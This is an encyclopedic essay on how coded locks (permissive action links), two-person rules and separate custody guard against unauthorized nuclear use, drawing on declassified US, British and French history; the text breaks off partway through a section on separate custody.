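# Code locks and separate custody as safeguards against unauthorized nuclear use

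## Unauthorized use and the ways to prevent it

Unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon means arming, launching or detonating it without an order from the person or body entitled to give one. Besides fences, sentries and checks on personnel, states have relied on two main safeguards. One is a coded lock in or near the weapon, which keeps it from working until someone enters the right code. The other is separate custody, in which one organisation holds the warheads and another would fire them. The United States moved from civilian custodians to locks during the Cold War, while the Soviet Union added locks to a system of military custodians.

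That history raises two questions. The first is whether a lock can replace a separate custodian. AI developers and governments now use or propose cryptographic controls on trained AI models and the chips that run them, and the second question is whether these controls resemble the lock or the custodian.

### Accidents, orders and unauthorized acts

Unauthorized use is the deliberate use of a nuclear weapon without an order from someone entitled to give it. It includes a bomber crew dropping a bomb on its own initiative or on the order of a general who has no right to give that order. If the president orders the crew to drop the bomb, the use is authorized, even if the order is unwise. If a technician sets off a bomb by plugging in the wrong cable, that is an accident. The distinction matters because most devices that prevent accidents do little to stop people who want the weapon to go off.

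In *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), engineers at Sandia Corporation, an American weapons laboratory, divided the hazards into equipment that fails by itself, equipment that fails because of fire or shock, human mistakes, and deliberate unauthorized acts. They rated spontaneous failure as extremely unlikely. They worried more about deliberate acts, because the precautions then in force were mostly designed to prevent mistakes, and large numbers of weapons were ready for use within minutes.

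Present-day American warheads contain a switch called a stronglink. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, the switch responds only to one complex pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Lightning has almost no chance of producing that pattern, but a person who has the pattern and the right equipment can send it. The department requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in any credible accident. The chapter gives no matching figure for deliberate misuse, and it is hard to see how anyone would calculate one, because a determined person does not act at random.

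Older documents often don't separate accidents from unauthorized use. The Department of Defense has defined an "accident involving nuclear weapons" to include an unauthorized launch that could create a risk of war. Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, covered both dangers in a memorandum for RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more sensors to keep a weapon from firing in the wrong circumstances.

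### Readiness against restraint

Preventing unauthorized use is difficult because the weapons must remain usable. Nuclear deterrence rests on an enemy's belief that a retaliatory strike will come if the leader orders it, even after a surprise attack. A control must therefore let the weapon work whenever a proper order arrives and keep it from working at all other times. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, call this problem the "always/never" dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. The official American term for the devices and procedures that meet both requirements is use control.

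In his introduction to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), Tertrais describes a conflict between protecting nuclear weapons from attack and preventing their unauthorized use. Weapons are more likely to survive an attack if the military disperses them, keeps them moving and lets commanders fire without waiting for orders from the capital. They are safer from misuse if they are stored together and top leaders keep the codes. In the same volume, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan apply this to Pakistan. A warhead in a guarded vault, apart from its missile, is hard to steal but easy for an enemy to target, while a warhead on a mobile missile in the countryside is hard to target but easy to steal.

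Tertrais argues that states have tended to err on the side of "always". Until the early 1990s, he writes, American and Soviet captains of ballistic missile submarines were technically able to launch without outside input, and British captains still could in 2013. Readiness is also easier to measure than protection against unauthorized use. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes an instruction in which US Strategic Command, which runs the country's long-range nuclear forces, treats the probability that crews will receive and carry out a valid order as a testable quantity.

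The trade-off between safety and readiness is not fixed, though. The Sandia engineers thought that careful design could sometimes make weapons much safer with negligible loss of readiness, and that a safer weapon might even make a higher state of alert tolerable. They also saw a danger in making every weapon depend on a signal from the centre, because an enemy or saboteur who blocked the signal would disarm a large part of the force without destroying anything.

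War makes it harder to reconcile flexibility with protection against unauthorized launch. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) considers an American president who orders a small nuclear strike and then has to leave the White House by helicopter. For a limited strike, crews receive a code that unlocks only the chosen missiles. But a president who fears losing contact may release a universal unlock code, which would let missile and submarine crews launch everything they have. Strategic Command and the Pentagon could then order further strikes that the president had never approved. If the fighting paused, restoring control would mean physically carrying new codes and equipment to each missile base and submarine. That often takes a full day at a missile base, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port. The paper concludes that no system can give a president both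 the flexibility that war requires and complete protection against unauthorized launch. This argument concerns a war that has already gone nuclear and doesn't address how well locks work in peacetime.

### An order on its way to a bomber

In a hypothetical country with one bomber base, only the prime minister may order a nuclear strike. The base's munitions squadron has custody of the bombs, meaning that it physically holds them in a bunker and is responsible for guarding, maintaining and releasing them.

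A prime minister decides on a strike and telephones the military command centre. The duty officer reads out some letters, and the prime minister answers with the letters on a card she carries. Her answer is an authorization code, which proves that the order is genuine but doesn't unlock any weapons. The command centre then radios the base with a second authorization code, which the bomber crew matches against one from a safe. The squadron brings out the bombs and the crew takes off, but the bombs still cannot arm without an enabling code, a number that physically unlocks the weapon or its launcher. The command centre is the code holder, the office that keeps the enabling codes and decides when to send them. It transmits the number, and an officer types it into a panel on the aircraft so that the bombs can arm.

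If a crew receives a genuine order but not the enabling code, it drops a dud. If the crew has somehow learned the enabling code, the bombs will work even without an order, and only the crew's own discipline prevents their use. An authorization code protects an honest crew against a forged order, but it does not stop a dishonest crew from acting without orders. The rest of this history therefore deals mostly with enabling codes and who keeps them.

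Sources use different terms for these codes. Lewis and Tertrais refer to "authenticating" codes, whereas the prime minister's card has an authorization code. The Department of Defense uses "authorization code" for the externally transmitted code that an American bomber's pre-arming circuit requires, although that code functions as an enabling code.

The example also shows the difference between authority and ability, which *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) treats as central. In most nuclear-armed states, legal authority over nuclear use rests at a very senior level, often with one person. Without controls, anyone who can reach a weapon has the physical ability to use it. Use control is meant to stop people with that ability from acting without authority.

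### Whom a control may have to stop

"Unauthorized" covers very different people, and a control that works against one may be useless against another.

- A thief is an outsider who takes a weapon by stealth or force, for a terrorist group, a foreign power or anyone else.
- An allied host is a country that has another state's weapons on its soil or assigned to its forces, and might seize them.
- A crew member is someone whose ordinary job puts a weapon or its launch controls within reach.
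- A commander is an officer whom crews are used to obeying, but who has no right to order nuclear use on his own.
- A faction in a coup is a group that claims to be the government, and may capture the channels through which real orders travel.
- The custodian is the organisation or officer that holds the weapons, and might use them, keep them or hand them to the wrong side.
- The lawful leader, or whoever holds the codes, can set the system in motion without having to defeat any part of it.

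Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, considered whether to put locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims in order of increasing technical difficulty. The first was to stop a lone psychotic, and the second was to satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control over weapons assigned to allies. The third was to stop American or allied troops from firing without permission in a crisis or in battle, and the fourth was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against the lone psychotic and would deter the troops. He did not think they could fully defeat a captor until engineers had built weapons that destroyed themselves when someone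 tried to bypass the lock.

Someone who captures a nuclear weapon has time to try to defeat its lock. Pauly and Sagan argue that even modern locks only delay whoever holds the weapon. Guards therefore still have to keep thieves out or recover a stolen weapon quickly, and guarding has sometimes been poor. Tertrais writes that in the mid-1970s a small group of terrorists could easily have stolen American tactical nuclear weapons in Germany.

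Wiesner's list omits the faction, the custodian and the leader, the last three entries on the longer list. France had faced two of these the year before. In April 1961 a group of French generals seized power in Algiers while a nuclear device was awaiting a test at Reggan, in the Algerian desert. As Gregory Giles recounts in the volume by Sokolski and Tertrais, the rebel General Maurice Challe told General Thiry, who was in charge of the site, not to explode his "little bomb" but to keep it for "us". Paris had ordered the test to go ahead, and Thiry fired the device on 25 April. It produced about 5 percent of the planned yield.

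Historians still disagree about how close a call this was. Pauly and Sagan think the fate of the device depended on Thiry, who actively considered the rebels' request. Giles doubts that Thiry delayed the test much, since technicians had yet to complete an essential component on 23 April and an earlier test may have been impossible. The rebels also would not have gained a ready bomb, because nobody could have detonated the device promptly without the equipment at the test tower. Even if the danger was smaller, Paris depended on Thiry's loyalty because he had the device.

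A strike that a president orders through the proper channel is authorized by definition, so even a perfect defence against unauthorized use would not prevent it. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) nevertheless wants major changes to restrain a president who would use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. Lewis and Tertrais would not go as far. In *Pressing the Button*, they suggest that Congress could require the president, when time allows, to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, none of whom would have a veto. By contrast, if command centre staff send out enabling codes without an order, that is unauthorized use, but the codes will still open the locks.

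### What each safeguard depends on

A code lock makes using a nuclear weapon depend on knowing a code. Because the code can be radioed to a bomber in seconds, the locked weapon can stay with the forces, ready for use. But the code is hard to take back, since a crew that has received it still has it after the leader changes her mind.

Under separate custody, a nuclear weapon cannot be used until one organisation agrees to hand over something needed to use it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes how NATO applies this to American weapons assigned to allied forces. An American unit transfers the weapon only after a valid order has reached the allied unit through NATO commanders and the American custodians through American commanders. The people making the transfer can notice that something is wrong and refuse, whereas a code lock opens whenever the correct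 code is entered. Separate custody delays use, however, and can leave weapons more vulnerable to attack. China keeps its warheads apart from its missiles and, according to Giles, has accepted greater vulnerability to a disarming first strike as a result.

A two-person rule divides control inside one unit. No one may be alone with a weapon or perform a critical step without a second qualified person, and under the American version each must know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorized move by the other. Lewis and Tertrais point out in *The Finger on the Button* that the phrase can also describe a separate official who verifies the leader's order, or two chains of command, one for launchers and one for warheads. That last arrangement is separate custody. It differs considerably from pairing two members of one crew, because both answer to the same commander, and he may be the one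 attempting unauthorized use.

States can combine all of these measures. How much control a lock adds depends on who holds its code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the codes for the proposed locks, down to the American custodial officer standing next to the weapon. If that officer held them, Wiesner noted, the weapons would be as ready as they had been before. They would also be under no more control than before, since the officer could again release a working weapon.

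## How permissive action links work

The American coded lock is the permissive action link, or PAL. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), it is a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code or combination. A PAL can include equipment and cables outside the weapon.

Much about these locks is secret. The Department of Energy, which builds American warheads, restricts access to information about use control under its order *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026). The public record consists mostly of declassified papers, official handbooks and the work of a few outside researchers. It gives a fair picture of what the locks do, but not of what is inside them.

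### From storage to relocking

In January 1961 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, set out the basic principle in a memorandum. He proposed putting a small coded receiver in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon and running a cable from it to an accessible connector. A switch in the receiver would interrupt the weapon's arming circuits until someone sent the right coded signal through the connector. The owner could change the signal.

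While a bomb with this kind of lock is in its vault, an open switch interrupts the arming circuits. When the enabling code arrives after an order to strike, two technicians plug a portable control box into the connector and enter the code. On some aircraft, the crew can enter it from the cockpit instead. The correct code closes the switch and completes the circuits.

Opening the lock does not arm the bomb. As Elliott explains in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005), a modern weapon also needs a separate signal to operate the stronglink. An environmental sensing device keeps the arming circuit from working until it detects the motions of a real drop or, in a missile warhead, the acceleration of a real flight.

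If the leader calls off the strike, the technicians can relock the bomb, which reopens the switch. Since the crew still knows the code, the technicians must also set a new one, which is called rekeying.

### From combination locks to 12-digit codes

The first locks were mechanical combination locks. Some blocked the space where a firing component had to go, some interrupted an electrical circuit, and others kept people away from the arming mechanism. Elliott notes that the locks allowed unlimited tries at the combination. In 1981, nearly twenty years after the first PALs, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, according to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987).

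Engineers sorted the electrical locks that followed into lettered categories. A declassified list, the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), gives the weapons and code lengths for every category in the table below except F. An archive dates the list to 1975, but the list is probably a little later because it mentions the Department of Energy, which did not exist until 1977.

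| Lock | Weapons | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Artillery shells, demolition charges, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | 5 digits | Unlimited tries |
| Category A | Pershing missile | One 4-digit code | Portable device plugs into the weapon |
| Category B | Several bombs, including the Walleye glide bomb | One 4-digit code | Cockpit control, relocking and rekeying; limited tries on later models |
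| Category D | Several bombs, Lance missile, artillery shells | Six 6-digit codes, any of which works | Selective unlocking, training codes, limited tries, disabling |
| Category F | Bombs for fighter aircraft | 12 digits | Similar to category D |

Category B made the lock practical for aircraft. It needed fewer wires than category A, so a pilot could operate it from the cockpit. Crews could also check that they had the right code before they needed to use the weapon.

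A category D lock has six valid codes, which let commanders choose which weapons to unlock. If different groups of weapons have different codes, one transmission can unlock the Lance missiles in one area and leave the rest locked. The lock also responds to a training code, which produces a useful response in an exercise without unlocking the weapon, and to another code that can disable the weapon.

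Older locks stayed in use alongside newer ones. In Elliott's inventory of the American arsenal around 2005, three types of B61 bomb for fighter aircraft have category F locks, while the bombs and cruise missiles for long-range bombers still have category D. He lists the type of PAL on long-range ballistic missile warheads as unknown.

The sources disagree on several details. In some accounts, the earliest combination locks had three digits and later ones had four, split so that two people could each know half. Some describe category A locks as having five digits. A few include a category C, with six digits and a limited number of tries, but most leave it out, and it may have been a late version of category B. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial website, describes PALs that need two different codes at nearly the same time, but according to the State Department's list, any one of six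 codes opens a category D lock. The official list is better evidence on this point, at least for the weapons it covers.

### The odds of guessing a code

A six-digit code has a million possible values, from 000000 to 999999. If six of them open the weapon, a random guess has 6 chances in a million of being right. Suppose the lock allows five guesses before it disables the weapon. Five different guesses then have a combined chance of

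5 × 6 / 1,000,000 = 30 in a million,

or about 1 in 33,000. The limit of five is an assumption, because the real limit isn't public.

With a single four-digit code and the same five guesses, the chance would be 5 in 10,000, about 17 times as high as with category D. With six valid 12-digit codes, it would fall to 30 in a trillion. Category D's six valid codes make a correct guess six times as likely as a single code would, but the two extra digits reduce the chance by a factor of 100.

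The limit on tries matters more than the length of the code. Without a limit, someone who keeps trying different codes will eventually find a valid one, and a longer code only delays them. A birthday or a row of identical digits is also much easier to guess than a code picked at random.

### Bypass and tampering

Designers of permissive action links were always more concerned that someone would bypass the lock than guess the code. A bypass makes the weapon work without the code, so a longer code does not prevent it. Stein and Feaver write that designers saw from the beginning that bypass was the harder problem.

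The safeguard described in Agnew's memorandum depended on the receiver being hard to reach. According to the computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), some early locks also carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. These measures would slow an intruder but leave the weapon usable.

In 1961 scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, began working on a weapon that would stop working if anyone interfered with its lock, rather than trying to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that the idea was sound. Stein and Feaver report that categories D and F use it. Too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, will disable such a weapon until the weapons plant reassembles it.

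The Department of Defense handbook describes two further features, neither of which is on every weapon. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components. A command disablement system lets people make the warhead inoperable by hand.

Stein and Feaver report a belief that no one could detonate a weapon fitted with one of the later locks without the code, even with the weapon in hand, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory. They don't say whose belief this was, and no published test supports it. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, writes a little more cautiously that bypassing early PALs was difficult but possible, and that bypassing the newest ones "does not appear to be possible".

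The Department of Defense's 1996 manual on use control describes PALs as devices that delay deliberate unauthorized acts, which is a weaker claim than preventing them. The political scientist Vipin Narang also describes the modern PAL as a device for delaying use. The Department of Energy order *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons*, approved in August 2026, contains the current official definition of use control as systems, devices or procedures that ensure timely authorized use "while precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation".

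The official wording is consistent with Stein and Feaver's account, since it must cover every weapon and procedure and they were describing only the best locks. But the 2026 order also requires measures to help recapture or recover lost and stolen weapons, so the department evidently does not rely on the locks alone.

If tampering disables a weapon, someone who could never detonate it might still ruin it by entering wrong codes, perhaps just before a war. The 2026 order uses the term "denial of authorized use" for any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working as intended. The Department of Energy requires protection against such acts as well as against unauthorized detonation and theft. A very low limit on tries would stop more guesses, but it would also make sabotage easier, and a tired officer could disable a weapon by mistyping the code.

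The order also deals with interference before a weapon reaches the armed forces. The department and its contractors must guard against parts with malicious content that could override or weaken use control. They must also check weapons in the stockpile to confirm that nobody has altered their use control devices. The controls must work from the earliest practicable point in assembly and stay in place until the latest practicable point in dismantlement. The order covers suppliers, software and factory staff partly because the people who make and install a lock could compromise it.

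### Launcher locks, authorization codes and safety switches

A coded switch system is a lock on the aircraft, missile or launcher. The 1996 manual describes two American versions. The Positive Enable System requires a code before an intercontinental ballistic missile can launch, and the Code Enable System requires one before the pre-arming circuits for bombs and cruise missiles will work.

The B-1 bomber shows how the two kinds of lock could work together. PALs protected its bombs in storage, but they were open before take-off when B-1s stood on nuclear alert, because the aircraft had no cockpit control for the PALs. In flight, the crew still needed a further code sent from outside to use the weapons. A launcher lock does little, however, to protect a warhead that someone has removed from its launcher.

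Navy weapons at sea traditionally did not have PALs, since there was little risk of capture, no foreign troops had custody, and radio contact with a submerged boat was difficult. Launching a missile from a submarine instead took several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. Bellovin writes that submarine-based missiles had a use-control system by 1997, and the 2020 handbook confirms that crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch.

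Sources are not always clear about which kind of lock they describe. Accounts of the Minuteman missile, which the United States keeps in underground silos, often mention an eight-digit "PAL" code. Elliott points out that eight digits do not fit any of the usual PAL categories. The mismatch would make sense if the Minuteman's lock was a coded switch on the missile system and people used "PAL" loosely.

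Authorization codes are different from PAL codes, which unlock the weapons themselves. Bellovin notes that the American president carries a card with authorization codes, and that the "football" briefcase also contains authorization codes. President Carter's card was once sent to the cleaners, and the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Both were serious lapses, but neither card contained a code that would unlock a bomb.

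Stronglinks can also look like coded locks, but their purpose is to prevent accidents. A stronglink needs a sequence of 24 signals and locks up if a single one is wrong. Bellovin notes that the sequence isn't classified. A PAL code has to be secret because a PAL is meant to stop unauthorized people, who could enter the code if they learned it.

Environmental sensors mainly prevent accidents, but Elliott observes that an adversary with a captured weapon would also have to launch it in the expected way. This hinders a thief who has a warhead but no missile, though it doesn't stop a missile crew, whose ordinary equipment produces the flight the sensor is designed to detect.

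### Who holds the codes

A government that uses PALs has to decide where to keep the codes. Elliott writes that if only one headquarters has them, its destruction or a break in communications could make the whole stockpile useless. If the codes go further down the chain of command, more people can misuse them or let them leak.

Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, that each code holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the codes in a given year and a 1 in 2 chance of surviving an enemy attack. With one holder, the yearly risk of misuse is 1 in 1,000, but an attack has a 1 in 2 chance of destroying the only copy. With ten independent holders, the risk of losing every copy in an attack falls to (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, but the yearly risk of misuse rises to about 1 in 100. Real holders aren't independent, since one attack may hit several headquarters and one conspiracy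 may include several officers, so the risk of losing all ten copies would be higher than this estimate.

Bellovin reports that American air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form, so an officer with the encrypted copy cannot unlock a weapon without the decryption key. He suggests that the message authorizing an attack could carry that key, although he has no direct evidence that it does. This arrangement would protect against theft of the codes at the base, but the base would still depend on a message from higher command, and whoever held the key would control use of the codes.

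Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1987 that the American system gave high priority to keeping the forces usable after an attack and allowed great flexibility in passing codes and in recalling control once a crisis subsided. The delays that Blair, Philippe and Weiner describe for missile bases and submarines suggest that recall would be slow in practice. Although a single bomb in a vault is simple to rekey, rekeying a dispersed force in the middle of a war is much harder.

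Commanders can limit the damage from a leaked code by sending fewer codes. With a category D lock, they can release the code for one group of weapons and keep the others secret, so a leak exposes only the weapons that share that code. They can also change codes regularly, so that a stolen code eventually stops working. Both precautions create more work for the people who distribute the codes and make it more likely that a crew will have the wrong one when a genuine order arrives.

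### What a correct code proves

A PAL verifies only that someone has entered a valid code. The arming circuits close in the same way whether the code came from the president, a code holder acting alone, a thief who copied it, or a very lucky guess.

Digital signatures could narrow these possibilities. They would let the weapon check that a message came from someone with a particular secret key without containing that key, so a thief who took the weapon apart would not find it. Bellovin found no sign that American PALs work this way. He thinks it improbable because their codes are too short for any known public-key system, the type of cryptography that includes digital signatures. He mentions a prototype PAL from the late 1980s that used public-key cryptography, but the United States never deployed it.

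Even a perfect signature would show only that someone had used the secret key, not that this person was still the lawful president or that the officer who sent the message had received an order to send it.

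## Two-person rules and split codes

A lock opens for anyone with the right code, so states also use the two-person rule as a check on the people who handle weapons, codes and launch keys.

### Two people together, or two halves of a code

The US Air Force set out its version of the two-person rule, the Two-Person Concept, in an April 2013 instruction. Each unit that works with nuclear weapons identifies "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task, so a technician may not enter one alone to inspect a bomb. The rule also applies during maintenance and at launch, when two officers each turn a key.

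The two-person rule has exceptions. A single-seat fighter has no room for a second person, and a 1996 US Department of Defense manual let specific safety rules waive the requirement, for example for flights on alert. According to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, a team may also break the rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but a war exercise doesn't count as an emergency.

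Split knowledge means dividing a code so that no one person knows all of it. If two officers both know the whole combination to a safe, either can come back and open it alone. If each knows only half, neither can open it alone, and they don't need to work in the same building. The protection ends when they combine the halves, though, because an officer who watches a colleague dial the other half then knows the whole code.

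How the code is split also matters, because someone who knows two digits of a four-digit combination has only 100 possibilities left to try. Early American combination locks allowed unlimited tries, so at ten seconds a try, an officer with half the code could have opened one in at most about 17 minutes. A better method is to give one officer a random four-digit number and the other the number to add to it to get the code, ignoring any fifth digit in the sum. If the code is 4071 and the first officer has 9350, the second has 4721, because they add up to 14,071. As long as the code is random, either number alone leaves all 10,000 codes equally likely.

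### Launching a Minuteman missile

Crews of two officers control the American Minuteman missiles from underground launch control centres. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how the crew of one centre, Delta One, would have launched its ten missiles:

1. An alarm sounds and a coded message arrives over the loudspeaker. The officers verify that it is authentic.
2. They unlock a small red safe that contains two launch keys, and each takes one.
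3. Each officer puts a key into a separate console. The commander reads out the codes and the deputy repeats them.
4. They turn the keys in unison. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.
5. Another launch control centre or an airborne command post sends a second "vote", and the missiles launch.

For the Minuteman II, this took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

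The current Minuteman III also needs an enabling step, which an officer quoted in Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a pistol. The crew then casts its vote by turning a key and three other switches at the same time. Since two separate crews must vote, a launch from the ground takes at least four officers. Voting also protects readiness, because several centres can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. If every crew on the ground were compromised, an airborne command post could launch the missiles by radio.

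The need for an outside input grew as crews became smaller. In *On Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League letter, Admiral Holland recalls that the Air Force decided to put coded locks on Minuteman when it cut crews from the four used in older Titan centres to two. He learned of this reasoning only some years later. According to Nuclear Companion, an enthusiast website, one of the two officers could sleep during a 24-hour shift from the mid-1970s. A sleeping officer might satisfy a rule requiring two people to be present but could not check the other's actions. The website says the Air Force modified the equipment to prevent a launch by one person.

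### American missile submarines

A submarine launch involves many more people. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, described the procedure used before October 1997. The launch message specified the forces, the targets and the strike time. It also contained an authentication value that had to match exactly a sealed value kept on board under two-person control. If everything was in order, the captain announced over the loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed. The executive officer, the second in command, made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew could act only after hearing both announcements.

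The Navy did without PALs at sea partly because the risk of capture was low and radio contact was difficult. Submarine officers also argued for years that a lock was redundant when so many people had to take part in a launch. After a Harvard conference in February 1986 discussed adding PALs to Trident, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, an article from the Naval Submarine League raised the concern that locks would make the system less reliable. Holland complains that critics never accepted the Navy's position because they thought mechanical safeguards were better than human ones.

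The critics had a point, because many of the people needed to launch a missile could not judge the order themselves. According to Lyman, the weapons crew relied on the two announcements. If the captain, the executive officer and the few people who handled the message had conspired, much of the crew could have helped them in good faith.

In 1992 a government commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended locking a critical part of the launch system in a safe that the crew could not open without a combination from outside. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's launch key. The safe has two locks with the same combination, and either one opens it, so a broken lock doesn't prevent a launch. A team on shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it. The crew works out the full combination from a value in the launch message. The system took full effect on 1 October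 1997.

Lyman does not call this a PAL, since it locks up one component rather than each weapon or launcher. He adds that the commission rejected the idea that a rogue crew might launch. Its reasons for the safe were that the end of the Cold War had made slightly lower readiness acceptable and that captains would have more confidence in a genuine order. Separate organisations create and distribute the authentication value and the safe combination, and only the top command posts hold both. A forger with one would therefore still need the other. The safe also means that a crew no longer has free access to everything it needs for a launch.

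### British reliance on procedure

Britain bought the Trident missile system but has no PALs. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) is the most detailed public account of its safeguards, written by a retired rear admiral who was the defence ministry's senior nuclear policy officer. It explains that two operators handle the prime minister's order at every stage. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate the message. They decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material that match the sets used in the prime minister's presence.

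Gower attributes the absence of PALs to Britain's "last resort" policy. Each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine captains with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. If the missiles needed a code from London, a captain might be unable to carry out those instructions. Each submarine therefore carries all the information needed to launch.

The letters may give the captain wide discretion. Acton (2007) lists four possible instructions, which the historian Peter Hennessy heard from a nuclear planner: join the Americans, sail to Australia, retaliate, or "use your own judgement". Acton had also heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate.

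On 15 November 2007, the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that British submarine commanders could, in theory, launch without a code from the prime minister. Space Daily's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), an AFP story, reports the Ministry of Defence's reply that safeguards like PALs were "not relevant" because a launch required key individuals from a crew of 150.

*Newsnight* also reported on the WE.177, a bomb Britain developed for both the Royal Air Force and the Royal Navy (Walker, 2019, *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme*). Until 1998, a person could arm the air force's bombs by turning a small bicycle-lock key, according to *British nukes were protected by bike locks* (Smith, 2007). Headquarters can withhold a PAL code, but a metal key works for whoever has it, so control of these bombs depended heavily on guards and the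 crews themselves.

The government had considered a stronger safeguard. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet that quotes archive papers shown on *Newsnight*, the chief scientific adviser Solly Zuckerman suggested PALs to Defence Secretary Denis Healey and wanted "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders in difficult circumstances, and the plans went no further.

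The last-resort policy is a serious reason for leaving submarine missiles unlocked, although it explains less well why bombs at air bases were unlocked. The appeal to officers' loyalty is a weaker argument. Robert Forsyth, who served on Polaris missile submarines before leaving the Navy in 1981, wrote in a published response to Gower that he and the other officer responsible for authorizing a launch had privately agreed not to fire unless there were positive indications that Britain was under attack. Gower accused him of conspiring to disobey explicit orders, but noted that Forsyth's own account was the only evidence of the agreement.

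Their pact would have blocked an authorized launch rather than caused an unauthorized one. A code lock would not have helped, because it cannot make a crew fire. But if Forsyth's account is accurate, the two officers who were supposed to be separate safeguards had agreed in advance to depart from their orders.

### The arithmetic of collusion

A simple formula shows how much such agreements matter. Suppose that someone proposes an unauthorized act that needs two people. Each of them, deciding separately, would wrongly comply with probability *p*. There is also a probability *c* that something corrupts both together, such as a conspiracy or a commander whom both obey. In the remaining 1 − *c* of cases, both comply with probability *p* × *p*. The total risk is

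*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*².

To take illustrative numbers, let *p* be 1 in 1,000 and *c* be 1 in 10,000. The risk is then

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. Without the shared cause, it would be 1 in a million. The second person makes the act about ten times less likely than it would be with one person, rather than a thousand times less likely.

The table shows the results for different numbers. For three people, *p*³ replaces *p*², and *c* is the chance that all three are corrupt together.

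| People who must comply | *p* | *c* | Risk per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 101 |
| Two | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Two | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 51 |

Once the shared cause dominates, more reliable individuals or a third person barely help. Halving *c* cuts the risk almost in half.

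Weapon designers use the same arithmetic for stronglinks, the switches that prevent accidental detonation. Bellovin quotes the physicist Sidney Drell, who explains that one stronglink gives protection of about 1 in 1,000, so a standard of 1 in a million requires two independent ones. Elliott notes that a weapon generally has two different stronglinks, presumably so that whatever defeats one will not defeat the other.

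Two members of a crew are harder to make independent, because they share a commander, who may also decide who serves together. They learn to respond to a given message in the same way. They also receive orders from the same source, so if a forged message passes the authentication check, both may comply in good faith. The second person helps only to the extent that he or she would notice something the first missed, or refuse when the first agreed. A second launch centre reduces the influence of any one crew commander, but both centres belong to the same force. A separate agency with its own commanders could provide more independence.

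Personnel screening mainly lowers *p*. The 1996 US Department of Defense manual emphasised allegiance, integrity and trustworthiness. Wiese describes screening as a way to remove both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse a genuine one. Forsyth would presumably have failed screening for the second reason if anyone had known about his pact.

The US Department of Defense's current official policy, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), requires continuous evaluation of the reliability of everyone involved in American nuclear weapon operations. It also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a two-person team that could gain access to a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's category for information about how someone might defeat a weapon's use control, so the ban keeps people who may know how to bypass a lock from being responsible for preventing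 that.

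## Warheads held by a separate agency

Under separate custody, a commander who wants to use a nuclear weapon without an order must win over or overpower custodians who report to a different superior. The early American custodians were civilians, while the Soviet ones were soldiers of the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate.

### From the depot to the launcher

In the earlier example of a country with one bomber base, the base's munitions squadron kept the bombs. Suppose the government now moves them to a depot 100 kilometres away, run by a storage service under the interior minister. The table shows how a strike order would move through this arrangement, using invented times.

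| Step | Time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister sends a release order to the storage service and a strike order to the air force | 15 minutes | An enemy who cuts off either organisation stops the strike |
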